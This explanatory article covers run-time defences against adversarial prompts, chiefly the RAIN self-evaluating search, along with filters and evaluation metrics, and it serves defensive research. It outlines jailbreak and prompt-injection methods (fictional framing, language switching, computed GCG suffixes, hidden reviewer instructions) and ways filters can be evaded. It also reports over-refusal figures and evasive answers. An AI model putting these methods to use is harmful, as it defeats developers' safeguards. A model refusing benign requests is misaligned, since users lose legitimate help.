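# RAIN, filtering and run-time monitoring as defences against adversarial prompts

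## Adversarial prompts and where a defence can act

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes or computes to make a language model act against its training or its instructions. Attackers often want text that the developer trained the model to refuse to write, such as instructions for a crime. Developers can resist such prompts by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights unchanged and add safeguards that run while the model is in use. Some of these filter prompts or responses, and others monitor a response as the model writes it. In RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), the model evaluates its own unfinished text and goes back to an earlier point if it rates the text badly.

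### How a model writes, and how it refuses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, write the probability of a whole text of n tokens as a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In a conversation, those earlier tokens are the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response generated so far. The software takes the most likely next token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the calculation. Ordinary generation has no step that removes a token. The model may go on to write a correction, but the mistake remains in the text from which it computes everything that follows. If the product displays the response as it arrives,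 the user has also read the mistake.

Refusal training works on these same probabilities. Developers show the model examples of good refusals and reward it for responses that people prefer, until openings such as "I cannot" become very likely after a harmful request. This creates a tendency to refuse, which other text in the prompt can outweigh. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much this tendency depends on the opening words. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but that share fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced refusal-trained models to begin with the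 first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not naturally start one halfway through a harmful answer. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly penalises what it would write after one. The models they tested were small and are now old, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes the same reliance on the first few tokens in most later safety-training methods. Because a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely, a run-time defence might help by removing that opening.

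Newer models are still somewhat vulnerable to adversarial prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 hazardous prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten with eleven known attack techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The mean gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. If every model counts equally, this implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, since a model may have failed to understand the rewritten prompt or refused because it looked like an attack.

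### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and computed suffixes

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt from the user that obtains content the model should refuse. Prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's instructions. The user may type it, or a third party may hide it in a web page, document or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The victim of the hidden form, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, is often the user. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) mentions academic papers with hidden text that orders an AI reviewer to write a favourable report.

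Writers use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, while Correia and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subclass of prompt injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) separates the two by their disguise, with a jailbreak making a harmful request look benign and an injection making user input look like a system instruction. The distinction matters to a defender because a filter trained to recognise dangerous content can detect a model's explanation of how to commit a crime, but may miss an injected instruction to forward a message, which is ordinary in wording and harmful because of who gave it.

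People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. NIST sorts these methods into two groups. Some make the model's goals conflict, for instance by assigning it a role in which it cannot both follow the user's instructions and refuse. Others put the request into a form the model understands but its safety training hardly covered, such as a less common language.

In an automated search, a program appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and alters it over many rounds, keeping the changes that make compliance more likely. The resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, need not mean anything to a human reader. Many such searches aim only to make the model's reply begin with a few affirmative words, which fits what Qi and colleagues found about openings. Some suffixes work on many different requests, and some work on models other than the one used in the search. Another automated method uses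 a second language model to write readable attempts and revise them after each failure. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack of this readable type on the model Vicuna used an average of 34 queries per target, compared with 256,000 for a suffix search.

### Before, during and after generation

Suppose a user writes, "For my crime novel, write a scene in which a retired burglar tells a young journalist how he used to get into locked houses." This request could well come from a novelist or from someone who wants a usable guide.

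An input filter reads the prompt before generation and can block the request, so that the model writes nothing. But the filter sees only the request, which doesn't determine whether the model will describe an old man's regrets or a working method. A strict filter turns the novelist away, while a lenient one leaves the problem to later checks. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, notes that users get past filters by placing a dangerous request inside a fictional scenario, changing the language or replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. A defender can also alter the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, which may break a computed suffix. NIST warns that such changes can be expensive or make the model's answers worse.

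During generation, a check can read the prompt together with the prefix. The first 32 tokens of the scene might contain only a kitchen, some rain and a cup of coffee, with nothing to flag. Two hundred tokens later, the burglar may be listing tools and steps. The system can then stop, or it can rewind to an earlier point in the response and continue differently. Phan and colleagues run a check every 32 tokens and go back to the last prefix that passed. Any such check has to judge the scene before it is finished, and a sentence that sounds like the start of a manual may turn out to be the start of a warning. Each check also takes time, and a user who watches the text arrive may read a harmful passage before the next check.

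An output filter runs after generation, so it can check the finished scene to see whether the burglar gets to the practical part. By then the model has generated the whole response, and the user has either waited for it or already read it. A filter that checks only the response also misses the context of the request, which an exchange classifier includes by judging the response together with the prompt. Neither method can detect what the reader will do with the scene, or a second conversation in which the same person asks for the missing details.

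Combining checks helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases. NIST cautions that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may share failures with the model they monitor. If the fictional frame misleads the model, it may also mislead a classifier built from a similar model.

### Counting successes and false alarms

The simplest description of a defence uses two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful response, as judged by a stated test of harm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the defence wrongly flags. The table gives invented figures for 100 harmful prompts, each tried once, and 100 harmless ones.

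| Defence | Harmful responses obtained | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Lenient filter | 15 of 100 | 15% | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Strict filter | 4 of 100 | 4% | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Refuse everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The last row has a perfect attack success rate, but nobody could use the product it describes. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Real models can have a milder form of this problem. Chao and colleagues pair 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. With no added defence, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests and Vicuna refused 9%. The readable attack mentioned above failed on every harmful request to Llama-2 and succeeded on 69% of those to Vicuna, so some of Llama-2's apparent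 strength may come from a general tendency to refuse.

In practice, harmless prompts greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false-positive rate can block many harmless prompts. If 1,000 prompts in a million are harmful, the lenient filter's 2% false-positive rate would block 19,980 harmless prompts. Even if the filter also caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, fewer than one in twenty blocked prompts would be harmful.

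The attack success rate can also mislead by understating the risk, because attackers may try again. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, but Qi and colleagues point out that sampling many responses under varied settings can be enough to produce a harmful one.

Both rates also depend on what the evaluator counts. When Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 300 prompts and responses, a rule that looked for fixed phrases agreed with the humans 56% of the time, and the language model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. One purpose-built safety classifier missed 60.9% of the harmful cases. The same attack would therefore score very differently under different judges. Results on harmless prompts depend on which prompts are tested. *Mitigating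 Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. It reports an over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts that receive a refusal or an unhelpful response. That share includes refusals by the model itself, so it can exceed the false-positive rate of an added filter. Since benchmarks also differ in their prompts and attacks, Maple and colleagues consider success rates from separate benchmarks hard to compare.

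### What the attacker knows and can query

A success rate also depends on the attacker. In a static attack, the attacker prepares prompts, such as a collection of published jailbreaks, without regard to the defence under test and needs no prior access to the defended system. In a transferred attack, the attacker does all the trial and error on one model, often one with downloadable weights, and then uses the resulting prompt on another.

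A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, and can calculate how a change to the prompt alters the probability of each token. A black-box attacker can only submit prompts and read the model's responses. NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers in between, such as one who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack to get past a particular defence. Access to the weights helps but is not necessary, because an attacker who knows or guesses that a filter exists can learn by observing which prompts it blocks.

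Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on undefended models and replayed them against the same models with defences added. One defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. On Vicuna, the filter cut the success rate of computed suffixes from 80% to 3%, but the rate for a popular hand-written jailbreak, which is ordinary English, stayed at 90%. The 3% applies to an attacker who does not know about the filter. NIST lists attacks that also search for low perplexity, so that the suffix reads more like normal text. Chao and colleagues therefore treat replayed attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and they call for adaptive tests. NIST reports that in the older field of image classification, researchers repeatedly published defences they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks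 later broke those defences.

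## How RAIN generates, judges and rewinds

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) designed RAIN to make a language model's responses less harmful without changing its weights or collecting examples of good behaviour. They released the paper in September 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in May 2024. Defence against adversarial prompts was a side interest. The abstract of an early version described RAIN as a new baseline for defending against computed adversarial suffixes, but the conference abstract mentions only harmless and truthful answers. In the paper, Li and colleagues note that they did not design RAIN as an adversarial defence. Their published code reads adversarial suffixes from a file the user has prepared in advance, so the attack in those runs is static, and they make no claim about adaptive attacks.

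In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, people rank responses, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The process keeps four large models in memory at once. It also takes a lot of human work. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the reward model alone required 33,000 prompts with human rankings. RAIN asks the language model a question about its own text instead of using a reward model.

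Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. The first is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and others, that a model learns almost all its knowledge before any safety training, and that this training only teaches it which kind of response to give. If that is right, a model without safety training could already write the harmless response, and the task is to select it. The second is that models can often recognise harmful text even when they have just written it. Earlier researchers had used this ability to label training data, and Li and colleagues use it while the model is responding. RAIN depends heavily on this ability, because a model that cannot tell harmful text from harmless text cannot guide its search, and the smallest models they tested judged little better than chance.

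### From a chain of tokens to a tree

RAIN builds a tree of possible continuations, whereas ordinary generation produces a single chain of tokens. The root is the prompt plus the part of the response RAIN has already fixed. Each other node is a token set, a short run of tokens of a chosen length. A node's children are alternative continuations of the text that ends at that node. RAIN obtains them by sampling the model q times and records the probability p of each, the product of its tokens' probabilities.

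The early version of the paper illustrates the search with the prompt "How to rob?". The model first offers two candidates, "To rob" and "For robbing". RAIN picks "To rob", the more promising one, and samples two continuations, "a bank" and "a shop". The model rates these as harmful. RAIN returns to the root and lowers the value of "To rob", and of "For robbing" too because the two are similar. Both candidates now look bad, so RAIN samples a third, "Robbing is". Its continuations, "illegal" and "a serious", rate well, and RAIN fixes "Robbing is" as the start of the response.

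Two loops, one inside the other, carry out this process. The inner loop runs many trial searches from the same root, and each search has five steps:

1. Starting at the root, RAIN selects a child, then a child of that child, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which is a node with no children yet.
2. The model judges the text from the beginning of the conversation to that leaf.
3. RAIN uses the score to update the leaf, the nodes above it and some of their siblings.
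4. It samples new token sets from the model and attaches them to the leaf as children.
5. It returns to the root and keeps the whole tree, with all its records, for the next search.

The last step is the rewind. When the inner loop stops, the outer loop fixes one child of the root as the next piece of the response, and the text including that piece becomes the new root. The outer loop repeats until the model produces the token that marks the end of a response. A user who sees only the fixed text can distinguish RAIN from ordinary generation only by the longer wait.

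RAIN judges short pieces of a response and stores the verdicts, so one bad result can steer later searches away from everything that begins the same way. A simpler way to use extra computation is to write a complete response, judge it, and write another if the verdict is bad. However, each new attempt draws on the same probabilities as the last, so a model with a strong tendency to comply will probably comply again.

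### The question the model answers

To judge a text, RAIN inserts it into a fixed prompt that begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful." The prompt instructs the model to consider only the content of the conversation and to choose between two labelled options, harmless or harmful. A choice of "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores -1.

Language models are sometimes biased towards the label A or B regardless of what it stands for. RAIN therefore prompts the model for a judgement twice, swapping the meanings of the labels the second time, and averages the two scores. A model that answers A both times gets +1 once and -1 once, which average to 0. Without the swap, this bias would make every text look harmless, or every text harmful, depending on the order of the options. If each answer is a definite A or B, the average can only be -1, 0 or +1. The early version of the paper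 has only one order of options, so Li and colleagues seem to have added this safeguard while revising it.

A developer also uses the question to set the goal of the search. In an experiment on truthfulness, Li and colleagues asked whether an answer was truthful and told the model to treat speculation as dishonest. In another, they asked whether a film review was positive and added a third option for neutral reviews. The search procedure stayed the same. They call this alignment without data because nobody supplies examples, but somebody still has to describe the goal in words, and the word "harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts.

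Li and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot edit this question, because the defender controls it and keeps it separate from the user's prompt. The protection is only partial, because the judge can still see the user's text. In the robbery example, the judged text includes the user's question and the beginning of the answer, and the algorithm also passes a node's context to the judge. The model would therefore process an adversarial suffix both when it generates and when it judges. A suffix computed only to produce a compliant opening may have little effect on the judgment, but an attacker who knew about RAIN could try to influence both.

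Such short pieces are also hard to judge because "To rob", for example, contains no harmful instruction, and a model that rates it badly is guessing what comes next. RAIN reduces the guesswork by looking ahead. The value v of a node is the average score of all the judged texts that begin with it, so "Robbing is" takes its value partly from "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". The longer the search continues below a node, the more the node's value reflects how the text might continue.

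### Choosing which branch to try

RAIN cannot try every branch, so it needs a rule for choosing among the children of a node. If it always took the child with the highest value, it might settle for the first acceptable one and never find a better one. Spreading the searches evenly would waste most of them on bad branches. Li and colleagues adapt a compromise from PUCT, an algorithm that Rosin published in 2011 for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. At each node, RAIN selects the child with the largest value of

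v + c · u, where u = p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the child's value so far, p is its probability according to the model, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to it and its siblings. The constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to value, and Li and colleagues use c = 2 in all their experiments. The term u is large for a child with high probability and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits that child and rises slowly as the search visits its siblings instead.

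Suppose the root has three children, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (These numbers, and the scores below, are invented.) Before the first search, N is zero, so u is zero for every child and the rule cannot separate them. Li and colleagues specify that RAIN then takes the most probable candidate, which is A. The model judges A harmful, giving it v = -1 and n = 1. Now N = 1, and the rule gives:

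- A: -1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 2 = -0.4
- B: 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.6
- C: 0 + 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1 = 0.2

RAIN explores B, even though the model was twice as likely to write A. Suppose the model judges B harmless. B then has v = 1 and n = 1, and N = 2, whose square root is about 1.41:

- A: -1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = -0.15
- B: 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.41 / 2 = 1.42
- C: 0 + 2 × 0.1 × 1.41 / 1 = 0.28

RAIN selects B again. The search added children to B at the end of the last visit, so B is no longer a leaf and the selection continues one level down. Suppose B has two children, B1 with probability 0.6 and B2 with probability 0.4. Neither has been visited, so RAIN selects B1, the more probable one. The model classifies the text as harmless with the labels in one order and harmful with them in the other, so the score is 0. B's value is now the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

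That still leaves B ahead of A and C, so the fourth search also goes through B. Among B's children, the rule gives B1 a total of 0.6 and B2 a total of 0.8, because RAIN has already visited B1. RAIN tries B2, which scores +1. The table shows the totals for the three children of the root after each search.

| Search | Text judged | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | -1 | -0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
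| 2 | B | +1 | -0.15 | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | B, then B1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 | B, then B2 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The exploration term raises A's total from -0.40 to 0.20, although the model has not judged A again. If every visit to B and its descendants had scored +1, the fifteenth search would have returned to A. By then A would also have children, so the model would judge a longer text and might rate it differently.

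The rule helps against attacks that make a harmful opening very probable, because the probability p affects only the exploration term, which the judge's score can outweigh. With c = 2, a child that scores -1 on the first search has a total of -1 + p before the second. Since p cannot exceed 1, this total is never above zero, while any unvisited sibling has a positive total. Even if an attacker raised the probability of compliance to 0.95, RAIN would still try something else next.

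The length of a token set also affects the balance. Because p is a product of token probabilities, it falls as the set gets longer. Ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.8 have a joint probability of about 0.11. With c fixed at 2, longer token sets therefore get smaller exploration terms, and the search relies more on the values it has already recorded.

### Updating values along the path and beside it

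After each judgment, RAIN updates the value of every node on the path from the root to the leaf using a running average. If a node has value v after n visits and the new score is S, its value becomes (v · n + S) / (n + 1), and its visit count rises by one. This is how B went from 1 to 0.5 to 0.67 in the example above.

Because each judgment takes time, RAIN also uses it to update siblings of the nodes on the path. It uses Sentence-BERT, a separate pre-trained model, to turn each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. For each node, RAIN stores the average embedding of the texts that begin with it. It compares two siblings by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. RAIN therefore needs a second model in memory, although Li and colleagues list needing no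 additional models among its advantages over reinforcement learning.

If the similarity, sim, exceeds a threshold, the sibling receives part of the new score. The paper's Equation 2 is:

v ← (v · n + γ · sim · S) / (n + γ · sim)

n ← n + γ · sim

The score counts as only a fraction of a visit, so n need not be a whole number. The constant γ, which is at most 1 and set to 0.2 in the experiments, reduces that fraction further. Li and colleagues introduced the threshold and γ to limit the effect of inaccurate embeddings, which can make two texts appear more alike than they are.

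Their own illustration does not match the equation. The model judges "To rob a bank" and gives it -1. "To rob" lies on the path, so its value goes from 0 to -1 and its count from 0 to 1. "For robbing" does not, but has a similarity of 0.5 to "To rob". With γ = 1, they write, its value goes from 0 to -0.5 and its count from 0 to 0.5. The count is right. For the value, Equation 2 gives:

(0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 × (-1)) / (0 + 1 × 0.5) = -0.5 / 0.5 = -1

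The figure of -0.5 is the numerator before the division. Starting the count at 1, as the early version of the paper does, wouldn't give -0.5 either, but about -0.33.

The discrepancy matters because most siblings have no visits when they receive their first update. For such a node, v · n is zero and γ · sim cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the node takes its neighbour's full score at any similarity that passes the threshold. The discount then affects only how heavily that score counts against later ones. If Li and colleagues meant the value itself to shrink with the similarity, as in their illustration, the equation does not do this for an unvisited node.

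In the example with A, B and C, suppose C's similarity to A is 0.8, which passes the threshold. After A scores -1, Equation 2 with γ = 0.2 gives C a value of -1 and a visit count of 0.16. The selection rule then gives -0.35 for A, 0.65 for B and -0.81 for C. B is still the next choice, but C, which the model has never judged, now ranks below A, which the model judged harmful. Under the other reading, C's value would be -0.16 and its total about 0.03, above A's. Under the equation, a single direct score of +1 would raise C's value from -1 to 0.72, but the search would have to visit C first. It could take a long time to visit a harmless answer that happens to share its wording with a harmful one.

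### When every branch is bad

The search can only choose among the token sets it has sampled, which is a problem when an adversarial suffix makes a compliant opening very likely. If the model would begin with a refusal 1% of the time, ten samples have less than a 10% chance of including a refusal. They may all be small variations on the same harmful opening, which leaves no good branch for any selection rule to find.

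RAIN therefore samples one more child whenever it is about to select among the current node's children and finds that their values are all low and their embeddings vary little. The second condition avoids some unnecessary sampling, because low-value children that differ from one another may still lead to different continuations, while near-copies probably won't.

Suppose that A, B and C from the example have each been visited once and scored -1. Then N = 3, and the selection rule gives totals of 0.04 for A, -0.48 for B and -0.83 for C. With only these three, RAIN would return to A and look for something better below it. If it samples a new child D with a probability of just 0.05, D's total is 2 × 0.05 × √3, or 0.17, so the next search goes to D. In the robbery example, "Robbing is" enters the tree this way.

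RAIN samples each new branch from the model's own probabilities given the attacker's prompt, so a new branch may repeat an earlier one. RAIN has no stored refusal or list of safe openings to insert. It can make an unlikely response much more likely, but only if the model produces that response within the sample limit.

### Fixing the next piece and stopping

Three settings control when the inner loop ends: a minimum number of searches Tm, a maximum number T, and a value threshold V. After each search, RAIN looks at the root's most-visited child. The loop stops if RAIN has completed at least Tm searches and that child's value is at least V. Otherwise it continues until it reaches T searches. The minimum prevents a single lucky verdict from ending the search, and the maximum limits the delay. In the example, B has three visits and a value of 0.67 after the fourth search. RAIN would stop there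 if Tm = 4 and V = 0.6, but would continue if V were 0.7.

RAIN chooses the branch with the most visits because visit counts reflect how well a branch has scored over repeated searches. A child with one visit and a score of +1 has a perfect value, but that value rests on one judgment of one short text. The selection rule sends more searches to children with good values, so a high count usually means that a branch kept scoring well as the text below it grew longer. The link is loose, though, because a similarity update adds a fraction of a visit to a sibling even when the score is -1.

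The conference version of the paper describes the final choice in two ways. In the text, Li and colleagues divide each visit count by the total to get probabilities, then use these to sample the next token set. In the pseudocode (Algorithm 1), RAIN takes the child with the most visits. The early version has the second method in both places, so the revision may have changed the description without changing the algorithm.

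The two methods can give different levels of safety. After four searches in the example, A has one visit, B has three and C has none. Algorithm 1 selects B. Random choice would select B with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4, even though the model judged A harmful on its only visit. More searches would usually reduce A's share, but the exploration term still causes occasional visits to bad branches. Under random choice, each of those visits raises the chance that the user receives a bad branch, so Algorithm 1 is clearly the better reading for a defence.

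Neither method guarantees a harmless response. If the search reaches its limit T before any child reaches the threshold V, Algorithm 1 still fixes the most-visited child and moves on. Li and colleagues' description of RAIN as searching until the model rates the output as harmless is therefore accurate only when the search succeeds within that limit. The algorithm has no step that blocks the response or replaces it with a refusal. A developer could add one by checking whether the chosen child's value is below V, but this would wrongly block some answers.

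A successful search need not end in a refusal. When a user asked for a good way to total a car, ordinary generation produced a list of things to crash into. With RAIN, the model said that totalling a car has serious financial and legal consequences and suggested consulting a professional. The judge rates responses only on whether they are harmful, so an evasive answer can score as well as a useful one.

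RAIN can abandon anything it has tried in the inner loop, but it cannot rewind past the pieces that the outer loop has fixed. In the burglar scene, if RAIN has fixed the harmless opening and the old man then starts to explain his method, RAIN can look for another way to continue but cannot take back the set-up. How early RAIN detects the problem depends on how many levels of the tree it explores before fixing each piece. Every search requires new samples from the model and at least two judgments, one for each order of the labels, so looking further ahead makes the user wait longer. On the larger models, Li and colleagues found that RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on average.

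## What RAIN achieved and what it cost

Li and colleagues tested RAIN in 2023, on models that are now old. Most of their experiments used ordinary prompts. In the one that used adversarial suffixes, RAIN prevented some of the harmful responses on every model, and its effect was by far the largest on the largest model.

### The test with adversarial suffixes

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520. Li and colleagues tested Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained further on ChatGPT data, with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights (7B, 13B and 33B). They computed the suffixes by running GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search method Zou and others had published earlier that year, for 100 steps. In the white-box test, they computed a separate suffix for each request and each model. In the transferred test, they computed a single suffix for many requests, using the 7B and 13B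 models together, and tried it on all three sizes. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack and method of generation | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ordinary generation | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| White-box, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transferred, ordinary generation | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transferred, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

In the white-box test, RAIN reduced the number of successful attacks by four-fifths on the 33B model but by only about a sixth on the 7B model, where most attacks still succeeded.

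The names of both tests can be misleading. Only the 33B column shows a transferred attack in the usual sense, because the attacker used the other two models to compute the suffix. The white-box attacker knew each model's weights, but the attack was still static because the attacker did not account for RAIN when searching for a suffix.

The rates also depend on the test of harm, which Li and colleagues took from Zou and others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three models with downloadable weights. Attacks that used a less common language had a mean success rate of 96.0% when a rule searched the responses for keywords, but 2.7% when the language model Qwen3 scored the responses using published instructions. The rates with and without RAIN use the same definition of success, so the difference between them is probably more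 reliable than either rate alone.

### What each part of the search added

Li and colleagues also removed three parts of the search one after another, using LLaMA-2-chat 13B, a model with refusal training, under the same white-box attack. With the complete method, 19% of the attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 22% without the updates to similar siblings, and to 25% when they also removed the step that samples an extra branch if all the existing ones look bad. It reached 27% when they also set the exploration constant c to zero, so that the search always followed the branch with the highest value.

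Each part seems to help a little, but Li and colleagues give no error margins, and differences of two or three points could partly be chance. The order of removal also affects how much each part appears to help, since the exploration term might have mattered more with the other two still in place.

The paper reports no success rate for this model without RAIN, which is a larger gap. If the model alone failed against 80% of the attacks, as Vicuna did, then judging and rewinding produced most of the improvement and the three refinements added little. If it failed against only 30%, the refinements contributed more than the basic method.

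### Ordinary prompts

The main experiment used sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, without adversarial suffixes. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless responses from 82.2% to 97.0%. It did not raise the share for GPT-neo, a family of much smaller models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights.

Because RAIN uses extra computation, Li and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that uses even more. In this method, the model writes 500 complete responses to each prompt and selects the one it judges best. The table shows the share of final responses that were harmless.

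| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Best of 500, by the model's own choice | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

On the 7B models, generating 500 responses brought almost no improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible texts for random sampling to find good ones, while RAIN uses each verdict to guide its next search. They count the 500 responses as a 500-fold increase in time. This is a fair measure of computation, but a service with enough hardware can generate independent responses simultaneously, whereas each of RAIN's searches depends on the results of earlier ones.

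Since GPT-4 was the judge in these tests, Li and colleagues checked its ratings against those of people. Ten annotators, none of whom had co-written the paper, rated responses from LLaMA-2 13B in shuffled order. They rated 89.5% of the ordinary responses and 96.6% of the RAIN responses harmless, compared with 91.1% and 98.3% for GPT-4. The annotators were slightly stricter but found almost the same improvement, which supports the HH results. The annotators did not rate responses from the suffix test.

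A defence can also look good by refusing too much. GPT-4 rated the small models slightly less helpful with RAIN, but Li and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness for the large ones. They did not measure how often RAIN refuses safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal would be most visible.

The judge can also approve a poor answer. In the truthfulness experiment, RAIN raised LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers from 69.2% to 74.1%. One question asked about the effects of a circle of salt, an object in folk magic. Without RAIN, the model described the circle's protective powers. With RAIN, it denied that circles of salt exist, then discussed plant roots, blood pressure and icy roads.

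### Why larger models did better

RAIN can steer towards harmless text only if the model can recognise it. Li and colleagues measured this ability by comparing the models' verdicts on HH responses with GPT-4's.

| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% |
| LLaMA 13B | 60% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% |
| LLaMA 65B | 84% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 98% |

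A simplified calculation shows how much the judge's accuracy matters, assuming it is the same for harmful and harmless texts. Of 1,000 ordinary responses from LLaMA 30B, 822 are harmless and 178 are harmful. A judge with 81% accuracy approves 666 of the harmless responses and 34 of the harmful ones, so 95% of the approved responses are harmless. Of 1,000 responses from LLaMA 7B, 644 are harmless and 356 are harmful. A judge with 52% accuracy approves 335 of the harmless responses and 171 of the harmful ones, so only 66% of the approved responses are harmless, barely more than the 64% before the check.

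This fits the 500-response experiment on LLaMA 7B, which ended at 64.4%. On LLaMA 30B the experiment reached 88.1%, below the calculated 95%. One probable reason is that the errors are not independent. A model that misjudges one answer to a question is likely to misjudge similar answers, and more samples do not correct that. RAIN's repeated verdicts on different pieces of a response may avoid some of these errors, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

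The same dependence could explain why RAIN helped Vicuna 33B far more than Vicuna 7B in the suffix test. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy on LLaMA and LLaMA-2, not on Vicuna, whose further training may have changed its judgement. They also used ordinary conversations, and a model may judge differently when the text includes a suffix.

Accuracy on this test does not fully predict how much RAIN helps. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 13B judged only 61% of responses correctly, yet the share of its own responses that GPT-4 rated harmful fell from 8.9% to 1.7% with RAIN. RAIN also raised the share of positive film reviews written by LLaMA 7B from 62.1% to 82.1%. This smaller model could hardly tell harmful text from harmless text, but recognising a favourable review is presumably easier. A developer would therefore need to test how well a model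 judges the particular kind of harm at issue, because its size alone is a poor guide.

### Waiting for the answer

On HH prompts, RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues observe that the extra time shrinks as models become safer. This follows from the stopping rule, because a model that writes harmless text from the start reaches the required value within the minimum number of searches.

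An adversarial prompt should instead lengthen the search, perhaps to its maximum, if its suffix fills the first branches with harmful text. Li and colleagues report no times for the suffix test or for any model smaller than 30B, so their fourfold figure describes favourable conditions.

Later measurements showed a much larger slowdown. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, found that RAIN took 20.03 times as long as ordinary generation with Llama 3 8B, 8.88 times with Mistral 7B and 22.59 times with Vicuna 7B. They had an interest in the comparison because they were proposing a competing method, which compares possible next tokens with descriptions of unwanted content. It took between 1.27 and 2.02 times as long as ordinary generation.

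Ganon and colleagues suspect that the difference from the 2023 figures comes from their use of chat models, which write longer responses. Longer responses slow ordinary generation too, but RAIN also has to evaluate the conversation repeatedly as it grows. Model size may be another reason. A small model with poor judgement evaluates text inconsistently, so no branch reaches the required value quickly.

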